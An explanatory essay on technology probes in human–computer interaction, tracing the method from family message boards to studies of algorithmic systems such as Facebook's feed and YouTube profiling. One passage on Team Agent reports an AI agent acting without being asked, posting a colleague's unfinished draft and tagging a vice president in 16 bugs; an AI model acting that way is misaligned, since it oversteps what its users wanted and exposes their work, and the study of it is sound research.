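# Technology probes: studying how people think about algorithmic systems by giving them a working tool

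## What a technology probe is and where the method came from

The messageProbe was a digital message board for families whose members live in separate homes. In 2002 researchers from the United States, France and Sweden placed it in the homes of one American and one Swedish family for weeks. A person tapped an on-screen pad of sticky notes with a pen and wrote or drew on the new note, which appeared at once on the screens in the other homes. The researchers wanted to see how the families kept in touch, whether the device would keep working in an ordinary house, and what the families would think to ask for after living with it. They did not plan to develop it into a product to sell.

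A technology probe is a simple working tool that researchers give people to learn about them, test the technology and prompt ideas for new technology. Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues named the method and set its rules in *Technology Probes* (2003). They wrote for human–computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them, and researchers there still use their definition. *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026), a study of people who talk with their possessions through a digital agent, repeats it almost unchanged.

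The method came out of interLiving, a three-year project funded by the European Union to design communication technology with families. The usual practice in HCI was to interview people, build a design and then test it to see what they liked. Hutchinson and colleagues argued that by the time users saw anything, the idea was already settled, and users could comment only on details of the interface. Families were also hard to study at home. Nobody could film a family from morning to night, and Conversy, Mackay and colleagues warned in *VideoProbe* that researchers, who all have families too, easily mistake that for expertise about other people's families. The project's researchers first planned to place "seeding" technologies in the homes, samples of what they already wanted to develop, and collect criticism of them. They used probes instead because probes left open what to build.

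### Three goals and five features

A technology probe serves three goals at once, and Hutchinson and colleagues tied each to a discipline. The social-science goal is to understand what people need and want in their own surroundings, so the team interviewed the families at home before and after the trial. The engineering goal is to field-test the technology under everyday conditions, such as failing networks and children grabbing the pen. The team built the probes to log dates, times and actions automatically, so that they could reconstruct how people had used the device. The design goal is to get users and researchers thinking about technologies that do not exist yet, and for this the team held workshops in which family members made imaginary gadgets out of paper, clay and pipe cleaners.

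A probe can look like a prototype, an early version of a product that its makers test and improve. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguished the two in five ways.

| Feature | Technology probe | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | One main function, perhaps two or three more within easy reach | Often many layers of functions, some of them still missing |
| Flexibility | Open as to use; researchers encourage people to reinterpret it | A definite purpose and an expected manner of use |
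| Usability | Not the main concern; the design stays fixed during the trial | A primary concern; the design changes as users comment |
| Logging | Essential, as material for research and for discussion with users | Possible, but not a primary goal |
| Design phase | Early, to challenge existing ideas; researchers then throw it away | Later; researchers improve it step by step |

The rule on usability is the one most likely to surprise a software developer. Researchers may deliberately leave out a function as a provocation, a design choice meant to make people question something they take for granted. If they added the function halfway through because somebody complained, they would lose whatever they might have learned from the complaint. But the probe must still be reliable. Conversy and colleagues wanted one sturdy enough for daily use without technical support, since people soon abandon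 an unreliable device, and they admitted that this is in tension with the idea of a device that is "unfinished" and open to interpretation.

### The messageProbe in five homes

The American family lived in three households within 15 kilometres of one another. Two parents and their two school-age children lived in one, and each set of grandparents had its own. Over six weeks in early 2002 they wrote more than 120 notes, nearly all of them plain text, and somebody in every household checked the board at least once a day. The two grandfathers wrote the most, followed by the father. The mother, who preferred the phone, and the two grandmothers wrote one or two notes each. Status updates were the most common kind of note, and many of them were about trouble with the technology, so the board itself prompted a good part of the notes.

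The two sets of grandparents wrote to the parents and children but not to each other, although everyone could see every note. When the researchers asked, they learned that this was normal and that the grandparents got along but had little need to talk. The notes were also full of attempts to arrange things like picking up the children, and from these the researchers learned how much work it took to coordinate childcare across three houses. Hutchinson and colleagues thought that interviews alone would probably not have revealed the grandparents' habit. That is plausible, but it is their judgement, since they had no comparable family that they only interviewed.

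People could add to notes on the board, move them or create new ones, but they could not delete them. The father's parents had never used a computer, and the simple interface was a good introduction for them. But being unable to delete notes made the grandfather so self-conscious about mistakes that he wrote many of his notes on paper first. The log recorded only what he put on the screen, so the researchers could learn about the paper drafts only by talking to the family or watching them.

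In Sweden the board linked the homes of two sisters. One shared a small flat with her boyfriend, and the other was married with two young children. Over several months in the summer of 2002 they produced more than 200 notes. The sisters already constantly exchanged notes, calls and answering-machine messages, and they carried on in the same way on the board. Their partners, who had never communicated much like that, used it less. The tone was more playful than in the American family. One sister played connect-the-dots with her niece over the board, and the two children sometimes fought over the pen. One couple kept the board in their bedroom and switched it off at night because of its noise and light.

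Both families had technical problems. In the American family, the mother's parents needed a new modem and a new network address, and electrical interference disturbed their pen. In Sweden, the board sometimes stopped working, and zooming was slow. Members of both families wanted a sound or a light to announce new notes, though the Swedish family recognized that this might annoy someone who was busy. The Americans found the board fun but too unreliable for anything important. This limits what one can conclude from the notes, because a family won't send urgent messages through a channel it doesn't trust.

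### The videoProbe in four homes

The second device, the videoProbe, was a screen in a white box with a small movable camera on top. When something moved in front of the camera, the screen acted as a mirror. If the scene then stayed still for three seconds, the device took a picture and sent it to the other household. Unless somebody saved them, pictures lost their colour, faded to white and vanished after five days, so that people would keep making new ones. The researchers placed four videoProbes with two French families, one in each of two households per family.

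Hutchinson and colleagues could report only first impressions: children and young adults pulled faces at the camera, took odd close-ups and photographed handwritten messages. Conversy and colleagues followed the devices through about a month of use. One father discovered from the pictures that his mother had visited that day, which his wife had forgotten to mention. When a mother went into hospital for foot surgery, her family photographed their own feet, decorated with jokes, for her to find when she came home. The two accounts differ on who was in the French households, as the 2003 paper describes two siblings as brothers and the fuller report describes them as a brother and a sister.

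One episode shows why the method needs several kinds of material. The log recorded both households of a family browsing pictures during the same few minutes, and the pictures taken in those minutes showed at least one person on the phone. Only after the researchers showed the family these images did the family explain that the two households had been looking through the album together and discussing it over the phone. From the log alone, a researcher might have thought the overlap was a coincidence.

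The videoProbe caused at least as much trouble as the message board. The broadband provider cut the connection once a day and assigned a new network address, and the researchers wrote watchdog programs that checked the software and restarted it. They still had to visit the homes several times. Some family members liked to fiddle with the equipment and disconnected it by accident. In one house the camera faced a glass door to the garden, and the changing light repeatedly triggered it while everyone was out, until the researchers turned the camera and adjusted its sensitivity. The 2003 rules discourage such changes during a trial, but it is hard to see what else the researchers could have done.

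The families also worried about privacy, even though everyone had agreed to the installation. Most wanted to be able to delete an embarrassing picture before it went to the other household. Some wanted to shut the device down from time to time. The researchers saw from the images that these people turned the camera to the wall, and then they worried about forgetting to turn it back.

The workshops gave the clearest results for inspiring design. The American parents, whose notes had been about organising the children, built shared calendars into the refrigerator. The grandparents, who were tired of breakdowns and preferred pen and paper, made key hooks that registered who was at home. The children had barely used the message board, saying they were too busy or not at home, and they designed small gadgets to carry with them. The grandfathers had written the most notes, so designs based on the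 number of notes would have been aimed at them.

Conversy and colleagues recalled that the researchers had expected the videoProbe to lead to something more complex, but found that people valued single-function devices for their own sake. Mackay, Riche and LaBrune came to a similar view in *Communication Appliances*, after working with six French and Swedish families for nearly three years. They also wrote that their own devices and everyone else's lacked an easy way for ordinary people to decide who is connected to whom. It is hard to say how much of this they learned from the probes, because the same families had also taken part in nine day-long workshops, made home movies and completed cultural probes, the kits of open-ended tasks from which the technology probe developed.

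### A tool that changes what people do

Social researchers usually try to disturb the people they study as little as possible. Hutchinson and colleagues instead assumed that a probe would change how the families communicated, and they rejected the strategy of using technology only to gather "unbiased" data. They call a successful probe "co-adaptive", meaning that people adapt to the device and also adapt it to their own purposes. Reactivity is the general term for the change that a study, or the tool itself, makes in what people do and say.

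Because a probe changes the behavior it is used to study, readers of any probe study have to distinguish existing habits from behavior the probe caused. The 120 notes, for example, don't measure how much the American family wrote to one another before the researchers arrived. The interviews confirmed that the silence between the two sets of grandparents was an old habit, but the grandfather drafted notes on paper because he could not correct mistakes on the probe's screen. Both findings are useful, but only the first describes how the family already behaved. The interviews before the trial matter as much as those after it, since they are the only record of the family without the device.

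### The cultural probes of 1999

The technology probe appeared four years after *Cultural Probes* (Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti, 1999) introduced the idea of sending something out to people and waiting for what comes back. Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti were designers on Presence, a European project on technology that might make older people more present in their communities. They gave packages to older people in three places: the Majorstua district of Oslo; the Bijlmer, a large planned housing area near Amsterdam; and Peccioli, a village near Pisa. Each package held eight to ten postcards with questions on the back ("What do you dislike about Peccioli?"), about seven maps for marking places where a person went to be alone or liked to daydream, a disposable camera with a list of requested pictures, a photo album, and a diary for recording television, radio and phone use. People kept the package for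 some weeks and posted the pieces back one at a time.

The designers did not want to diagnose the older people's problems or take orders from them. In a reflection for the 2020 reissue of Dunne and Gaver's *The Presence Project* (2001), Gaver recalled working out nearly the whole plan with Dunne in an Amsterdam library, on the way home from their first visit to the Bijlmer. *Probes* (Boehner, Gaver and Boucher, 2012) lists their models from art as the Surrealists, the Situationists (a group of artist-provocateurs active in Paris from the late 1950s) and the boxes of games and cards that the Fluxus artists produced.

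Gaver and colleagues called the returned materials "inspirational data" and did not design the probes for analysis. They treated even the return rates as a sign of what each group was like. The Oslo group returned almost everything, and the designers thought them enthusiastic and diligent. The Bijlmer group returned a little more than half. The Peccioli group returned less than half, which the designers attributed to people being happily distracted by their daily lives. More ordinary explanations are possible. Researchers came to disagree about whether such returns are evidence or only inspiration, and Gaver, Pennington and Walker returned to the question five years later.

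As a working device, the message board had to run every day in a house without an engineer. It stayed in use for weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and habits to form, whereas a person fills in a postcard once. The board also recorded how it was used. Hutchinson and colleagues pointed out that even the closest precedent, the Placebo Project of Dunne and the designer Fiona Raby, placed thought-provoking objects in people's homes but did not use them to collect data. The designers of 1999 had seen no need for an explicit stage of analysis, but Hutchinson and colleagues required one, with the families taking part.

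Technology probes kept some features of cultural probes. The 1999 designers already thought of their packages as interventions that would affect the people who received them, which is a precedent for the later indifference to "unbiased" data. Both kinds of probe also leave users room to do something unforeseen. *The Presence Project* advised against turning cultural probes into a formal method, on the ground that the results might be beautiful but superficial. Hutchinson and colleagues did roughly that when they set out three goals and five features for technology probes, and this probably helped the method spread.

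The method spread. In *How HCI Interprets the Probes* (2007), Boehner, Vertesi and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers and judged the technology probe to be perhaps the most influential variant. However, their summary lists exploring usability as one of its purposes, which the 2003 paper had expressly set aside, and they found that some researchers were using probes to move towards a single product. The word "probe" is still used loosely. In *A Systematic Review of the Probes Method in Research with Children* (2024), Ibrahim, Antle and colleagues examined 25 articles and found so much variation that a newcomer would struggle to know which approach suits a given problem. It is therefore safer to check what a study did than to rely on the label.

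### From homes to algorithmic systems

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, predicts or decides, together with the people and rules around it. The software is often a machine learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Wikipedia has used one called ORES, which scored every edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. The system around ORES included the editors who acted on the scores and the customs they followed. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs or is affected by a system, including both the volunteer who removes an edit and the newcomer who wrote it. An algorithm audit is a systematic check of a system's outputs for errors, unfairness or other harm. Some writers use the term more broadly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counts six audit methods for online safety alone,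 including reading the system's code and surveying its users.

Most of what researchers want to ask people about algorithmic systems is out of sight, much as it was for interLiving in the home. People see a score or a ranking and seldom what produced it. Few have audited a model, so in an interview they would have to imagine the work before they could have an opinion about it. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *ORES-Inspect*, observed that most feedback on Wikipedia's models began with a single bad prediction that an editor noticed while doing something else. One wrong score isn't enough to tell whether the model errs regularly, or against whom. Editors would also look for different things. One may suspect that the model is unfair to newcomers, another that it misses vandalism on very short articles. Levonian and colleagues therefore built a working tool that let editors pick a group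 of edits, label them and compare their judgement with the model's. They called it a technology probe because they wanted to learn how editors think about auditing as well as how ORES performs.

Researchers now use the method for many kinds of AI tools. *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026) describes a probe that helped people with chronic illnesses retell their experience for different audiences. The researchers collected no ratings of its features and encouraged participants to criticise it and imagine alternatives. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports on a text editor in which AI helpers offer suggestions while a person writes. Both tools are more complex than the messageProbe. The illness probe took users through several stages, from describing their situation to choosing an audience and finding related experiences in patient communities, and the editor has separate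 panels for stating goals, setting up helpers and writing. The 2003 rule that a probe should have one main function has loosened, perhaps unavoidably, since people can hardly judge an AI system's choices without some way to see and change them. But when a participant ignores one of three panels, it may be unclear whether they disliked it or never understood what it was for. This problem rarely arose with the messageProbe, which was just a pad of notes and a pen.

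## When to use a probe, and which kind of tool

Using a probe means building a tool that works reliably, keeping it running and spending an hour or more with each participant, so it makes sense to check first whether a method that takes less work would do. The table compares six methods. Researchers use five of them to find out what people think of an algorithmic system. The sixth, the technical audit, examines the system itself, and is included because a researcher who hears from participants that a model is unfair will soon want to know whether it is.

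| Method | Question it answers | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | How many people hold an opinion, and how groups differ | Their reasons, and any view they would form only after seeing the system | Little per person, but hundreds or thousands of respondents and a carefully drawn sample |
| Interview about a described system | How people reason about the system, in their own words | Whatever they cannot picture from the description | About an hour per person, plus analysis; no software |
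| Usability test | Whether people can operate a tool, and where they get stuck | Whether they want the system at all | An interface close to finished, and a modest number of participants |
| Controlled experiment | Whether one particular change makes a difference | Anything the researchers did not think to vary or measure | Two or more versions to compare, and enough people in each group |
| Technical audit | How often the system errs, and against whom | What people make of the errors, and which ones matter to them | Access to the system's outputs and a standard to check them against |
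| Probe | What people notice, do and question once they have a working tool | How common any of it is, and what they would have done without the tool | A reliable tool, technical support, and hours or weeks of each participant's time |

A usability test and a probe can look identical to a participant, who tries a tool and talks about it in both. They differ in how the researcher uses the participant's complaints. The probe in *The Labor of Storytelling* turned each person's account of illness into three stories: one about recovery, one about chaos, and one that treated the illness as a quest. In a usability test, the researchers would have recorded who managed to produce a story and who gave up. In this study, they wanted participants to see what the AI had changed or left out, and to object to it.

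A probe is more useful than an experiment when researchers don't yet know what people will care about. To run an experiment, they must already know which feature to vary and which outcome to measure.

### What a survey delivers

No probe could produce figures like those in *Large Language Models in the UK*, for which Enock and Margetts (2026) questioned 2,002 adults online in December 2025 about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harm than benefit) to 100 (more benefit than harm), the average was 56.7. People who used chatbots at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than everyone else, after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education and politics, and men scored about 7 points higher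 than other respondents.

The figures don't show what people were worried about. Someone who fears for their job and someone who got bad medical advice would tick the same box. The 19-point gap may exist because using chatbots improves people's opinion of them, or because people who already like chatbots use them more. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Enock and Margetts told respondents that a chatbot generates text, speech or images in reply to a prompt, named examples, and ruled out voice assistants like Alexa and Siri. All respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot, then answered the questions on trust and attitudes. A definition like this makes sure that people are thinking of the same thing, but it can't give them any experience of using a chatbot.

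Even when the aim is to count, a survey's results depend on its sample. Enock and Margetts recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and region, but 92.7% of respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. Enock and Margetts acknowledged that their sample was probably more comfortable online than the public, and that their overall rates of use are unlikely to be representative.

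### The argument that use reveals what asking misses

The usual case for a probe goes like this:

1. Many people have no settled view of an algorithmic system they have never seen at work.
2. Using it gives them something to judge.
3. So use reveals views that questions miss.

Researchers often state as fact that probes uncover beliefs that direct questioning tends to miss. *Environmental Interaction* (2026), for example, says this of earlier probe studies with older adults. It may well be true, but to show it, a researcher would have to question people first, then give them the tool and compare the results. A study of Facebook from more than ten years ago came close to this.

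Facebook uses an algorithm to pick which friends' posts appear in a user's News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, built a tool called FeedVis to show people what the algorithm had left out. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, with a mix of gender, age, race and income close to that of the United States, and paid them $10 an hour for sessions lasting one to three hours. According to Social Science Space, a website on social research, the sessions ran from April to November 2013.

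Before showing participants the tool, the researchers asked them whether a public story posted by an imaginary friend would appear in their Facebook feed. From this and other questions, they concluded that 25 of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When these people missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or not logging in often enough. The other 15 knew about the filter, and most had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared far more than others.

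FeedVis then displayed up to a week of posts in two columns, one with everything the person's friends had posted and the other with only what had appeared in the feed. Another screen sorted friends by how much of their posting had appeared there. Participants could overrule the algorithm on two more screens, one for moving friends between "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly shown", and one for switching individual stories between shown and hidden.

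Fifteen of the 25 who had not known about the filter were very surprised at how much longer the full column was. Nineteen participants, including some who had known, were dissatisfied or angry. Yet as they scrolled through the hidden posts, many began to see why Facebook had left some out. Many of these posts were birthday greetings, likes and comments between friends that didn't concern the participant. By the end, 21 appreciated the filtering. On average they moved 17% of the stories they were given, but 43% of their friends. So people largely accepted Facebook's choice of individual posts but often disagreed with it about whom they wanted to hear from.

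These results support the argument only in part, because the 25 people who didn't know about the filter already had a settled view, which was wrong. They believed that they saw everything. Seven had concluded that friends missing from their feed never posted, and a few thought that those friends had left Facebook. One participant, on finding a friend's hidden posts, said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". If a researcher had asked these people how satisfied they were with Facebook's choice of stories, the question would have been about a choice they didn't know anyone was making.

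Using a system also doesn't always give people something to judge. All 40 participants had been using the News Feed, nearly all of them daily, yet most did not know about the filter. Those who knew had not been on Facebook noticeably longer and did not have more friends, but they opened it about 27 times a day on average, against about 7 for the rest. They included all seven people who managed a Facebook page or group, because Facebook showed managers how many people each post had reached. Everyone who knew about the filter had also tried to adjust their feed, though this may be a result of knowing as much as a cause. A probe has to show people something that ordinary use hides, because more time with the system may not reveal it.

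Eslami and colleagues found the study's best-known number, 62.5%, by asking a well-chosen question about an imaginary friend before participants opened FeedVis. The tool then revealed things the question could not, such as mistaken beliefs about particular friends, the difference between how people judged posts and how they judged friends, and the change from anger to acceptance within one sitting. An interviewer who had only described the filter might have recorded the anger and missed the acceptance.

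It is less clear that participants already held these views before using the tool. Someone who has just learned that Facebook hides posts can't have had an opinion on how well it does so. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a study of 40 Facebook users by the same group, identified ten "folk theories" that people form about how the feed works. It found that users whose display included hints about how the algorithm worked could quickly develop theories. Such hints can help get people thinking about an algorithm, but a theory formed quickly in a laboratory, with a researcher in the room, may not be one the person still holds a month later.

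Eslami and colleagues followed up with participants by email. They gave the interval as two to six months, although the Social Science Space account dates the follow-up to June 2014, more than a year after the earliest sessions. Thirty of the 40 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had begun to influence what they saw, for instance by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The paper says 83% changed their behaviour, which would be 25 of the 30, but it also says nine people reported no change. These results are all self-reported. There was no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened without FeedVis.

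People often hold no view, or a mistaken one, about the parts of a system they can't see. A tool that shows them those parts leads them to form views about specific cases, and some of these views last. Researchers still need to ask good questions beforehand, because otherwise they can't tell which views people already held.

### Building an ideal news feed

In a more recent study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had participants do the algorithm's job themselves. The participants were American social media users aged 18 to 24, also recruited through Prolific. The researchers wanted to compare what participants say they want in a news feed with what they click on.

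They began with a two-part survey. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Half the sources were low-quality: unreliable outlets, a conspiracy site and highly partisan pages. Participants reacted to these about as much as to the better sources, but gave the better ones significantly more coins.

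Kim and colleagues limited interview invitations to people who had reacted to low-quality posts but had given that kind of content one coin or none. Ten men and ten women took part in Zoom interviews of about an hour and were paid $40 each. Each participant chose one of three invented characters (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and described the values that should guide that character's feed. They then received 15 posts on a shared online board, ranked the ones they wanted and discarded the rest, explaining their choices while they worked. At the end, the researchers placed each participant's ranking beside the same posts ranked by number of Facebook reactions.

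The participants' feeds had little in common with the one ranked for engagement. The researchers compared them using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ranked lists are and gives more weight to the top places. By this measure, the participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement ranking than feeds drawn at random from the same posts were (p = 0.01). Participants put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, but leaned somewhat left, as the group itself did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and five mentioned entertainment.

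The ranking task brought out conflicts that a list of values would have hidden. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to set the parties against each other. Participants in a questionnaire can favour both accuracy and civility without having to choose between them, but this participant had to decide how to rank the post.

However, the survey seems to have captured a good deal on its own. When Kim and colleagues turned each person's ten coins into a ranking of content types, it was closer to the feed that person later built than to the engagement ranking. The survey gave the general direction in a few minutes, which would have been enough for some purposes. The hour of interview added the reasons and the hard cases.

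Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two took the point of view of a social media company and tried to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know American politics or the news outlets well enough to make one, and ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. A researcher who saw only the finished feeds could not have told the two pairs apart. The second pair is also a problem for the claim that using a tool gives people something to judge, because these two had plenty to judge but didn't know enough to judge it.

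The study also matters for interpreting the log data that a probe records. Kim and colleagues held that a choice made with time to reflect is closer to what someone really wants than a click made in a hurry, whereas many people assume that what users do is a better guide to their wishes than what they say. The log of the one-minute feed alone would suggest that these young people did not care about quality. But part of the difference in results between the two tasks could come from the design, since participants were timed in only one.

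Participants were choosing for an invented character, so they may have been more high-minded than they would be with their own phones. Kim and colleagues used characters to reduce the pressure to look good, and they admitted that this moved the answers further from everyday life. The study was not strictly a technology probe, because no working system ranked anything. But its participants started with a different understanding of feeds than the FeedVis group had eleven years earlier. They already said in the survey that feeds follow what people interact with, so a tool that mainly revealed that a filter exists would probably teach such users much less today.

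### Three kinds of tool

A researcher who uses a probe has to decide what to put inside it. The three main options support different claims.

Some tools are built on the real model's output, including FeedVis and ORES-Inspect. In ORES-Inspect, Wikipedia editors compare their own judgements with the model's actual scores. When a participant in such a study says that the system got something wrong, the complaint is about a decision the system really made. The researcher can therefore check the complaint against the output and make claims about how people judge that particular system.

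This works only if the tool reproduces the output accurately. Eslami and colleagues checked this by asking participants whether they remembered stories picked at random from the "shown" column, and with a few exceptions they did. But Facebook's data service sometimes failed to return a story, and a story counted as shown if it was in the feed, even if the person had never scrolled down to it. Researchers also depend on the company for access. FeedVis could make only 600 requests a minute, so people with many friends saw fewer days of posts.

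Real output also does not show why the system produced it. Participants could see that Facebook had hidden a brother's posts, but not why. Their explanations are evidence of how people think about the algorithm, but very weak evidence of how it works.

**A probe can simulate a hidden system.** Companies seldom let outsiders see what their systems infer about people, so Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Mirror*, used language models to guess what YouTube might infer from a person's watch history. Each participant downloaded their own history from Google, typically 20,000 to 40,000 videos. A language model read the transcripts and named up to three topics for each video, and the tool placed the videos on a map, with similar ones close together. Participants could zoom in on a cluster, read an automatic summary of it, or play the map forward month by month. Earlier simulations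 had used only 15 to 20 videos on an imitation of TikTok, so the profiles people reacted to hardly resembled them.

Fourteen daily YouTube users tried the tool in 60-minute sessions. Nine found its categories and summaries accurate. Twelve reflected on whether what they watched matched their interests and goals, and one was shocked at how much time they had spent on videos they hadn't really wanted to see. Five wondered why the tool was so accurate, which led them to think about how much data YouTube had stored.

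These findings are about how people respond to the idea that a platform profiles them and to seeing their own history laid out, not about YouTube itself. A summary of the topics of the videos someone has watched is likely to look accurate whatever YouTube infers. Participants sometimes confuse the simulation with the real system. One said of the recommendation algorithms, "They remember you," while looking at a map that a different company's language model had helped to draw. Kondo and colleagues are open about the simulation and call their method "hypothetical inference", but a researcher using one should also ask participants at the end what they think they have been looking at. If they believe they have seen the real system, their opinions of the company are based on a guess about what it infers.

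It is also hard to tell how much the tool did by itself, because the researchers were present throughout and prompted participants to reflect. One participant doubted that they could use the tool fully without guidance. All 14 participants had university degrees. Several said they meant to change what they watched, but the researchers did not follow up with them.

**A product already in use.** Researchers can use a product that people already work with as the probe instead of building one. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, did this with Team Agent, an AI system that joined group chats and shared documents at a large technology company. It filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions without waiting to be asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, who had used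 it for between a week and five months. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average.

The interviews revealed problems that arise only among people who have worked together for a while. When someone told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When the agent responded to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent could not read. Laboratory studies of AI "teammates" have mostly used short tasks, such as games and flight simulators, with strangers who have no such confidential conversations. A description can also fail to convey what using a tool is like. One participant had heard about the agent before using it but "never imagined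 it was going to try to be my friend".

Studying a product in use supports claims about what happens when a system enters people's routines, but it gives the researcher much less control over everything else. Team Agent was friendly, had wide access to files and acted without being asked, so nobody can tell from the interviews which of these caused the trouble. The developers also used the deployment to improve the agent, so people who joined at different times may have been describing different versions. The 2003 rule that a probe's design stays fixed during a trial is hard to apply to a product that people rely on for work.

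Participants can also be wrong about the product in interviews. One complained that nobody on the team had agreed to private messages from the agent, but the agent could start private conversations only with people on a list that the team had set up. The complaint still suggests that whoever set up the list had not explained it well, but a researcher without access to the settings might have reported a fault in the software. Another participant thought that the team had used its chat less since the agent arrived. Qadri and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not measure this, although the agent had taken part in more than 41,000 turns of conversation.

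Finally, a company that studies its own product has an interest in the result. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but the researchers who did the interviews had no part in building the agent. They also handled the recruitment and analysis, and gave the developers only the final findings and anonymous quotations. This is a reasonable safeguard, though both groups worked for the same organisation.

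### When a probe is the wrong choice

**Estimating how common an opinion is** requires a survey. It would be a mistake to cite 62.5% as the share of Facebook users who don't know about the filter, since it comes from 40 people around one Illinois town in 2013, and 40 is too few for a precise percentage anyway. Other studies chose participants in ways that can't show how common an opinion is. Kim and colleagues dropped four people whose clicks and coins agreed, because they wanted to understand the gap between the two. Qadri and colleagues sought out both people who liked Team Agent and people who disliked it. A probe can, however, supply questions for a survey. After the FeedVis sessions, for example, a researcher could ask whether people have ever thought a friend had stopped posting.

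An audit with a proper sample of outputs is the right way to find out whether a system is accurate or fair. Participants in a probe study can point to decisions that look wrong, and these may be worth following up, but they see only a few cases and may be mistaken about those.

**Finding out whether a change works** requires an experiment with a control group. To test whether showing people the hidden posts makes them more satisfied, for example, researchers need to compare them with people who don't see those posts. Eslami and colleagues recommended such an experiment as the next step.

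A probe is a poor way to observe people as they normally behave, because it can change what they do. Team Agent's users were more guarded in their chats because the agent was there, and FeedVis participants changed their settings after going home. Researchers who need undisturbed behaviour should look at existing records or observe people before introducing a tool.

Researchers don't need a probe to learn what people think of a system they already know well. To find out what daily users think of chatbots, an interviewer can ask about the last time one let them down, and perhaps look through some old conversations with them. A probe becomes worthwhile when the question is about something these users cannot see, such as what the company stores about them.

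A probe is a poor choice when the tool could do harm that the findings don't justify. FeedVis showed people that they had missed posts from family members and from friends who needed support. Most took it well, but one felt betrayed enough to leave the site. A similar discovery about a system that makes decisions about medical care or benefits could be much worse, and the researcher would have to be ready to help participants with the consequences.

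If a company has settled the design and will launch the system whatever participants say, asking them to imagine alternatives wastes their time. A usability test is cheaper and gives them a more accurate idea of what they can still change.

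## Building a tool that provokes reflection

Researchers have to decide what they want to learn from a probe before they can choose its features. In *DISCERN*, Khadpe, Le and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how line managers, the first level of management in a company, make decisions about their teams, and whether software could help. All the managers they studied worked for one large technology company.

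Before building a probe, they surveyed 57 managers, then interviewed 11 of them and showed them sketches of three possible tools. One would send the team short automatic surveys, one would let the manager weight objectives with numbers, and one would simulate what team members might say. The managers didn't want software to replace conversations with their teams. "Why are we trying to minimize talking to the people that these decisions affect?" one asked. Eight of the 11 disliked weighting objectives with numbers, but many liked the idea of laying out a decision as a picture, especially if they could attach data to it.

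Khadpe and colleagues then built DISCERN, an extension for Microsoft Excel. A manager enters a goal, such as choosing a day for remote work, and lists the options and objectives. DISCERN draws the objectives as a tree. The manager can split an objective such as "productivity impact" into smaller ones, and the extension adds a matching table to the spreadsheet.

Before testing it, they rewrote the three goals of a technology probe as aims of their own.

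| Goal | General meaning (2003) | Aim in the DISCERN study |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | Understand what people need and want in their own surroundings | Find out when and how managers want to write down their reasoning, and when they want to share it |
| Engineering | Field-test the technology under everyday conditions | Find out whether a tree makes it easier to think about objectives than a spreadsheet alone |
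| Design | Get users and researchers thinking about technologies that don't exist yet | Understand how the tool helped managers or complicated their work |

These aims are narrower than the originals. The engineering aim compares two ways of laying out a decision, which is closer to an experiment than to a field test, and a usability test could address part of the design aim. But they are specific enough that a team can check each design choice against them. For example, to learn when managers want to share their reasoning, Khadpe and colleagues needed a situation where a manager had someone to share it with.

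The study used role play. Four managers each led a team at an invented company, HeliCorp, and had to choose a remote-work day and a daily two-hour block of quiet time. Four people played the team, each with a character sheet of preferences that clashed with the others'. Each manager planned both decisions in one session and led a video meeting about them in another, using DISCERN for one decision and ordinary Excel for the other.

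### Five design choices

The usual advice is to give a probe a single function. Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, explain why in terms of the "attribution problem": when a tool has many parts, researchers can see that people reacted to it but not to which part. They wanted to know how data analysts would correct a machine learning model by changing a chart directly, for instance by dragging a point into another group, so they left out the rest of the interface and showed 20 analysts four simple charts of the same 50 films. They made the charts in Google Slides, partly because a familiar program would distract people less than a new one, and a researcher played the part of the model. Without a working model, these were design probes and not technology probes, but the reasoning applies to both.

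The Virtual Intimate Object may be the simplest working tool of this kind. *Reflective Design* (Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of it with five couples in long-distance relationships. Each partner had a small circle in the corner of their computer screen. When one partner clicked their circle, the other's turned bright red and then faded over twelve hours. The tool's only other function was to show the current state of the partner's circle when someone pointed at their own without clicking.

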